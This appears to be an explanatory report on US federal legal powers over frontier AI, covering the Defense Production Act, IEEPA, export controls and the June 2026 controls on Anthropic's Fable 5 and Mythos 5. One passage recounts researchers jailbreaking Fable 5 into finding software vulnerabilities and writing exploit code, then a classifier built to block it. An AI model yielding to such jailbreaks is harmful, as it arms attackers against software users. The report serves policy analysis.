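# US federal policy tools for frontier AI safety, and why many go unused

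## Who in the US federal government can act on frontier AI, and by what means?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the frontier as a moving benchmark, since today's most advanced model will be ordinary once better ones appear. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build them too.

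No US agency is responsible for regulating frontier AI models, and Congress has passed no general law on their safety. Federal officials who want to act rely mostly on laws written for other purposes, such as supporting wartime production, controlling exports and preventing consumer fraud. They also use presidential orders, government contracts and agreements with AI companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts AI risks into three kinds. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using a model to help break into computers or make a biological weapon. Malfunctions are failures or harmful behavior that nobody intended. The extreme form is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as the loss of many jobs at once, come from wide use across society. The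 report also says governments face a dilemma, because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed.

Federal tools address some of the three kinds of risk better than others. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a category of "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but prone to escape its operators' control would fall outside this category.

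### Five forms of federal action

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. It binds everyone it covers, including companies and agencies. Only another statute or a court ruling can remove it. Passing a statute can take years. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law despite years of work by both parties.

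An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. An order's force over a private company therefore depends on the underlying statute. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The department's power to demand them came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence.

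Presidents can issue executive orders quickly. Agencies usually comment on drafts and the Justice Department checks that they are lawful, but nothing enforces those steps, and presidents have skipped them. Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke one, and Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated. A court can stop agencies from carrying out an unlawful order. Presidents also issue memoranda and proclamations, which Richards finds no different in substance from executive orders.

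An agency rule has the same force as a statute if Congress gave the agency power to make it. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal that cites its legal authority, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after that. A White House office reviews significant rules before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. Trump has added a "ten-for-one" policy that discourages new rules.

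Issuing a rule takes months on paper but has taken much longer in practice. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that 16 rules it studied took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small and GAO had limited information on timing, but even the fastest rule took longer than the gap between one generation of frontier models and the next. To repeal a rule, an agency must go through the same procedure again. A court can also strike a rule down, and Congress can overturn it by joint resolution or refuse to fund its enforcement.

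Agencies do not have to invite public comment on contracts, grants, or military and foreign affairs functions, or when they have good cause to act quickly. Congress also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on public comment and court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can therefore impose a binding requirement without years of preparation, and the affected company loses the usual grounds for a lawsuit.

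Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers. An agency can issue guidance without public comment and withdraw it just as easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* reports wide agreement that policy statements are not binding, but less agreement about whether documents that interpret an existing law are. A company may follow guidance even if it isn't binding, because the agency that wrote it may also decide whom to investigate.

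Officials and companies can settle a voluntary agreement in days, but any company can ignore or leave it unless it is put in a contract. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed such an agreement with the White House in September 2026 and added dates to it in December. Each promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

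### The bodies that matter

- Congress writes the statutes, controls the agencies' money and can overturn their rules.
- The White House issues executive orders, coordinates the agencies and reviews their most significant rules.
- BIS decides which exports need a licence, and can tell a single company so in a private notice, an "is-informed letter".
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models but cannot block their release.
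- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the military, has a director who decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order.
- The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, buys AI under a June 2026 memorandum that, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls for faster adoption and for systems that stay "robust, steerable, controllable".
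- The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) is the White House task force that coordinates federal work on AI.

The SI Force is the newest of these. Trump announced it in a social media post, and the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, reported that its task is to keep the United States in the lead while protecting Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as its joint heads. By December, according to Stan, Clayton was chair, and the vice chairs included Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which houses both BIS and CAISI. Congress has given the task force no powers of its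 own, so its ability to compel action depends on the agencies its members run.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets safety reporting duties for AI developers.
- January 2024: The Commerce Department begins to require those reports, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal research group's survey of federal powers.
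- January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order and, as MeriTalk reported in *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*, orders a review of everything agencies did under it.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with a new level of hacking ability.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the order on covered frontier models and asks agencies to design a voluntary testing framework.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access to them.
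- June 26, 2026: OpenAI, at the government's request, opens its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it.
- Late September 2026: Six AI companies sign the White House accord.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the SI Force.
- December 3, 2026: The six companies and the SI Force agree on the first deadlines, which run to January 31, 2027.

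Eight of these eleven events fall within nine months of 2026, which suggests that the government has been active. But Congress passed no statute in any of them, and no agency finalized a safety rule after public comment.

### Four ways a tool can go unused

People who complain that Washington leaves its powers over AI unused may have quite different situations in mind.

A tool is *never invoked* if the power exists in law but no official has applied it to AI. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), for example, the president can allocate scarce materials and services. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, but considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

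A tool may be *invoked and withdrawn*, and the 2024 reporting duty is a clear example. Developers had to tell the government how their models performed in safety tests, including attempts to trick a model past its built-in safeguards, until Trump scrapped the requirement. The government had already found a legal route and used it, but the requirement ended because the president changed.

Officials may also have *used the tool for another purpose*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the DPA to have orders for masks and ventilators filled first. BIS designed its chip export controls to slow China's military and AI development, and those controls don't necessarily make American models safer. Such a power has experienced staff and a track record, so it should be easier to redirect than one that has gone unused for decades.

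The hardest case to judge is a tool *replaced by informal pressure without published rules*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, puts the GPT-5.6 launch in this category. OpenAI held back the model two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, and launched it widely only after Axios had reported a government green light. The think tank calls this a licensing regime in all but name, meaning that a model cannot be released without government approval. But the White House had already said in July, as Axios reported at the time, that it neither approved nor disapproved the release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the process "very productive". The think tank is also only inferring OpenAI's motives. The lack of a published standard is easier to establish, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell what a developer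 must do to satisfy the government or whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

A single power can move between these categories. The government used export controls against China for years before the Commerce Department applied them to an American company's models, and the threat of doing so again may now have some of the effect of a rule. Leaving a power unused is not always a failure. LawAI considers sensible regulation of frontier models necessary for national security, but it argues that a president should not normally create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

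### The tools and their use so far

LawAI wrote its survey while Biden's order was still in force, and concluded that existing powers, even combined, cannot create a full licensing regime. It considered the most promising powers to be the DPA, export controls, funding conditions, the FTC's powers and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. It ranked foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and a 1934 communications law lower. The DPA entries below also reflect an Axios report that Trump had not invoked the act as of July 2026.

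| Tool | Legal basis | Body in charge | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from developers | DPA, section 705 | Commerce Department | Invoked in 2024, withdrawn in 2025 |
| Priority for government orders | DPA, Title I | Six agencies, under a system BIS runs | Another purpose: pandemic supplies |
| Allocation of scarce goods, such as chips | DPA, Title I | The same agencies | Never invoked for AI |
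| Industry agreements with protection from antitrust suits | DPA, section 708 | President | Never invoked for AI, as of July 2026 |
| Subsidies and purchase commitments | DPA, Title III | Department of War | Another purpose: masks, vaccine supplies, circuit boards |
| Export licences for chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS | Used, mainly against China |
| Export licences for AI models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS | Used in June 2026 on Mythos and Fable |
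| Limits on foreign transactions | IEEPA | President, largely through the Treasury | Another purpose: chiefly sanctions |
| Conditions on contracts and funding | Procurement and spending laws | Department of War and other agencies | Used; Anthropic's designation as a "supply chain risk" went to court |
| Action against unfair or deceptive conduct | Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | Used case by case, with no general rule on frontier safety |
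| Government access to models before release | Executive order of June 2, 2026; no statute compels it | NSA, with the Treasury and Homeland Security | Used on a voluntary basis, under an unpublished framework |
| Company safety pledges | None; the September 2026 accord | SI Force | Used; first deadline December 31, 2026 |
| Compulsory approval before release | None; almost certainly needs a new statute | None | No formal regime; critics see informal pressure in its place |

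## Which emergency and defence laws could already reach AI developers?

The emergency and defence laws each cover only part of what an AI developer does. The government has used one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA), to make frontier developers report on safety.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs, and has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the definition now covers energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It arguably reaches a model that could help someone shut down a power grid. LawAI also points to guidance from the committee that coordinates the Act's use. The guidance lists cyberattacks, terrorism and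 pandemics among the dangers the Act can address.

Three of the Act's original seven parts, or titles, survive. Title I covers the order in which companies fill contracts, Title III provides money for industry, and Title VII contains various other powers, including the power to demand information. Presidents have lately used Title III the most. In July 2025 the Pentagon relied on it to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and in April 2026 Trump invoked it for several energy projects. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use the Act as a general tool to subsidize industries they favor. Title III is of limited use for AI safety. The government could attach safety conditions to the money, but a company could avoid them by turning the money down.

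### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. It lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. A December 2025 defence law then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but it was close to expiring. Bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date again, to December 11. The stopgap spending law that followed in September runs to the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On October 22, after the previous expiry date had passed, Trump invoked the Act to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes'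 *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

Section 708, which protects industry agreements from antitrust suits, would survive another lapse because the expiry clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, exempts it. It is less clear whether section 705, the power to demand information, would survive. Under its own wording, section 705 remains in force for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause does not list it as an exception. A company that received a demand during a lapse could therefore argue that the power had expired.

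A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The bill would change two of the powers relevant to AI. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to give information from $10,000 to $100,000, and it would limit Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Most Title I orders now require only the president's judgment that they would promote national defence.

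### Priority for government orders

Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to fill a defence-related order before any other, and to accept such an order if it is capable of filling it. Employment contracts are exempt. In the system BIS runs, an order can be rated "DO" or "DX". DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

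Suppose a cloud company has promised most of its AI chips to a private developer for the next three months. If an agency placed a rated order for the same chips to search government networks for security flaws, the company would have to fill that order before serving the developer. LawAI mentions similar proposals for getting the government computing power in a crisis. The order would let officials use the chips but wouldn't give them any say over the safety of the developer's model.

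LawAI also considers a much more aggressive use, in which the government could order companies that failed to meet safety requirements to prioritize work other than dangerous frontier models. It thinks this is unlikely, and agencies' use of priority orders during the pandemic supports that view. Even in that emergency, they used the orders to speed up the production of particular goods, never to hold it back.

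The power to direct production under the Defense Production Act (DPA) can also be used to remove a developer's restrictions on its model. That was the aim of the best-known threat to use the Act on an AI company, which had nothing to do with making models safer. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA to get the model on the Pentagon's terms. The department instead labelled the company a supply chain risk.

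### The power to demand information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The government can require reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

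The power has limits:

- The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's judgment, for carrying out the DPA.
- Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts.
- They must also make sure that no agency already has adequate data.
- If a company asks for confidentiality, the government must keep the information secret unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

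Because of the last of these, a reporting duty under section 705 may inform officials without informing the public.

In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the government can use section 705 to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS has mostly used the power for such studies. It surveys one industry at a time, and according to LawAI it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

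### Biden's reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the DPA in a new way, by requiring the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Until the department set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

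Companies had to describe their training work and how they protected it from interference. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a working model) and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require a company to pass any test or wait for an answer before releasing its model.

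The order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on, but LawAI concluded from the order's wording and later official statements that it was mainly section 705. The Commerce Department announced on social media in January 2024 that it had begun to require reports, but it published no details at the time about what it was asking for.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a formal rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, which would have turned a private request into a published requirement. Every quarter, companies would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would also have reported very large computer clusters suitable for training AI. BIS would then have sent them questions about safety tests, security and ownership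 of the weights.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether any of this was legal. They objected that the DPA is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found both arguments weak, and the text of section 705 supports that judgment, because a duty to report does not restrict production and the section does not require an emergency.

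LawAI gave more weight to the history of section 705. Earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden's order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The remark is not binding, but it shows how unusual Biden's use of the power was.

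Others doubt that the DPA can support anything stronger than reporting. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the president could force companies to submit models for government review before release. They argued that Title VII mostly helps officials administer the rest of the Act, and that the information power exists to find weak points in supply chains. In their view, making a company disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They recommended voluntary testing instead, and the executive order that Trump signed four weeks later also relied on voluntary participation.

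Their argument is strongest against a demand for the model itself. Biden's order was less intrusive, asking for reports about a company's work and the results of its tests. A court might well have accepted that, given how broadly Congress worded section 705. But the government would have had to explain how safety test results help it judge whether industry can support national defence. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

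Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report. BIS never finalized its rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could demand similar reports without asking Congress, as long as the DPA was in force.

### Agreements protected from antitrust suits

Competing companies that agree to delay their products or share sensitive information risk breaking antitrust law. LawAI reports that fear of this has discouraged AI developers from working together on safety. Section 708 of the DPA offers protection from antitrust liability for agreements the government approves. Companies could use it to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even agree to slow or pause the training of larger models.

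The procedure is demanding. The full text on govinfo, the government's online library of official documents, sets out these main steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
2. The official in charge, who must hold a Senate-confirmed post, issues rules for such agreements after public comment. The attorney general must approve the rules.
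3. The companies negotiate at meetings that officials from the Justice Department and the FTC also attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do.
5. The agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it, and a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out.

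A company later sued under antitrust law must prove that it followed the agreement and the rules. It loses the protection if the other side shows that its real purpose was to break antitrust law.

The Energy Department already has rules for section 708 agreements, which appear in the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made such agreements with medical suppliers to coordinate information sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) examined how the section applied to that emergency.

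In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on the kind of safety cooperation that section 708 could support. But White House backing alone does not give them the section's antitrust defence. To get it, they would have to follow the section's procedure, which would also make the agreement and transcripts of the negotiations public, except for any parts that qualify for secrecy.

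### Emergency limits on foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or foreign national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Such declarations are common. When LawAI wrote its survey, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act since 1976, and IEEPA was the sole or main basis for action in 65 of them.

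IEEPA's requirement for a foreign element is a bigger obstacle. If an American company sells a model to an American hospital, IEEPA normally doesn't apply. If the company sells the same model to a hospital in Germany, the president could in principle make the sale depend on a safety evaluation. LawAI suggests that the president could also require foreign developers to meet safety standards before selling to Americans.

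Biden's 2023 order used the DPA and also IEEPA, which it applied to cloud companies. The IEEPA part relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training a model capable of aiding cyberattacks. LawAI found this less controversial than the reporting duty under the DPA. It fitted its statute better because both the customers and the threat were foreign.

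IEEPA also has an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. The president cannot use the law to regulate personal communications or the exchange of "information or informational materials". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in *Marland v. Trump* and *TikTok v. Trump*.

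Nobody knows whether the exception covers model weights. A company could argue that weights are a file of numbers, and that sending them abroad is an exchange of information like sending a recording. The government could reply that weights operate a machine and that nobody can read them for their content. LawAI makes a similar point about weights in discussing free speech. The argument is harder to apply to a chatbot subscription, because the customer never receives the weights. The customer is paying for a service, but that service delivers mostly text.

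Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject IEEPA as the basis for a review system covering American companies. Their view is persuasive for domestic releases. IEEPA is more useful for sales abroad, although export controls cover some of the same transfers without requiring a declared emergency.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer than most laws to an off switch. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president shut down or take control of radio stations, as well as electronic devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles.

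Computers emit radiation at these frequencies as a side effect of running, so a government lawyer could argue that a data center is full of such devices and that a networked computer running a capable AI system can help someone navigate. This reading is strained because Congress was concerned with radio equipment, and the ability to give directions does not by itself make a data center a navigational aid. LawAI says such a use would have no precedent and considers it unclear whether courts would accept the argument, while Ball and Frazier dismiss it briefly.

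Even if a court agreed, the power would be crude. The president could shut down or seize equipment, but the section has no provision for testing a model or setting conditions for its release. Closing a data center would also cut off everyone else who used it.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons laws

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, even when the data didn't come from the government. A capable model might work out some of this data from public sources. LawAI suggests that the Energy Department could therefore require permits for models likely to produce it, and that the attorney general could ask a court to stop a release. The government would face free-speech objections. It might also struggle to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe someone would use the data to harm the United States.

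The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization develop or acquire a biological weapon. A 1998 law on chemical weapons contains a similar ban. Under both laws, the government can ask a court to stop the conduct before harm occurs. But a developer that releases a general-purpose model usually does not know that a particular customer intends to make a weapon. There is no precedent for using either law against the maker of a general-purpose tool.

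A separate program controls who can hold dangerous pathogens. LawAI doubted that courts would let the health department extend it to AI models, and the department itself appears to read its power narrowly.

### How the 2024 ranking held up

LawAI ranked the DPA first among the powers it found promising, export controls second and IEEPA third. It grouped IEEPA with section 606(c), another emergency power, but expected much less from section 606(c).

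LawAI's first choice, the Defense Production Act (DPA), has done worst against expectations. LawAI thought the government was reasonably likely to make further use of the DPA for AI oversight. Instead, Trump ended the existing use, and by July 2026 he had not invoked the Act for AI. His administration has repeatedly invoked it for energy and minerals, so it is not reluctant to use the statute. The change came from a different view of AI regulation, which a ranking based on legal powers could not predict.

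LawAI correctly predicted that the government would soon use export controls in new ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's models. LawAI also correctly predicted that officials would use contracts and funding as leverage, although the best-known dispute began when the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions on a model. Its doubts about the lower-ranked laws also look sound, because the government has not publicly relied on any of them to control a frontier model.

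### An order to test and halt

A president might order every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to send its safety tests to the Commerce Department, and to halt the model's release if the department asks. Existing statutes support the reporting requirement much better than the requirement to halt a release.

| What the order requires | Closest legal support | Main difficulty |
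|---|---|---|
| Send in existing test results | DPA, section 705 | The government must connect the results to the purposes of the DPA |
| Run new tests that officials design | DPA, section 705, but weakly | The section covers information, reports and inspections, and does not mention new experiments |
| Halt a release to foreign users | IEEPA or export controls | IEEPA needs a foreign threat and has the exception for informational materials |
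| Halt a release to American users | No clear match | Title I directs contracts, and section 606(c) concerns radio equipment |

The $10,000 fine for refusing to send results would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison might matter to its executives. The government could also seek a court order against the company under section 706 of the DPA. The company's best defence might be that it had already given the results to CAISI voluntarily, because section 705 covers only information that no agency already has.

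Suppose the company does send its results, and they show that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The department asks the company to delay the release. Section 706 would not help, because releasing the model would not violate the DPA. Officials could place a large priority order for the company's computing power to try to delay the launch. But a company with enough capacity could fill the order and release the model anyway, and a judge might see the order as a pretext.

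The test results would strengthen a case under the biological weapons law, because the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger. The government would still have to show that the company knowingly helped someone obtain a weapon, which is different from knowing that a stranger might misuse its product.

Limits on foreign users might do more in practice. If a company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, it might have to withhold the model from everyone. The export controls on Mythos and Fable had that effect.

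A company might also obey an order it believed to be unlawful. Section 707 of the DPA protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from paying damages as a result, even if a court later strikes the order down. If an order delayed a model's release, customers who had paid for early access could not recover their losses from the developer, so obeying could be cheaper than going to court.

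Developers could also voluntarily provide what the order lacks by promising in advance, through a section 708 agreement, to hold back a model whenever the department asked. They could do this without fear of an antitrust suit, but a developer that refused to join would remain free to release its model.

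## How did export controls come to be used against an American AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take a released frontier model off the market, a step the emergency laws could hardly support. It imposed the restriction through a letter to one company, Anthropic, and lifted it 18 days later.

### From the jailbreak to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this model is better at exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved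 its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

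The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws in it. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) compared the two accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and found the facts unclear.

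Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to it. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer later claimed in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern.

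The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

### How access came back

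That weekend, more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, according to the Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes at length. The letter meant that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", to the partners' foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers had been using. On the same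 day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

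Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. The Mythos line has stayed closed to the public even without the controls. In September, the company released Fable 5.1 to the public but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

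### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

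Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22** lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

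Under the second provision, BIS can impose the licence requirement through an is-informed letter. Once the letter arrives, the company must get a licence or stop the exports it describes. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had no such review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

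Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Germans as much as Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking ability gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

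Section 4817 is not tied to a list of countries, but it has its own process. Four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the steps in section 4817(b)(2)(B), which they understood to require consultation between agencies and public notice. Kessler argued that is-informed letters don't need the usual review. That may be a good defence under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the department could skip a step Congress wrote into section 4817.

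### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if the department can control a model as technology, a customer who uses the model may not have received that technology. Under the regulations, an export normally means sending an item out of the country. BIS also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

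If Anthropic gives a copy of Fable 5's weights to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, this is probably a deemed export to Canada, because the engineer now has the technology itself. But if a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the lawyer receives a few paragraphs of text.

BIS's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 are the best evidence that the lawyer's request involves no export. In them, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the case at the end of June.

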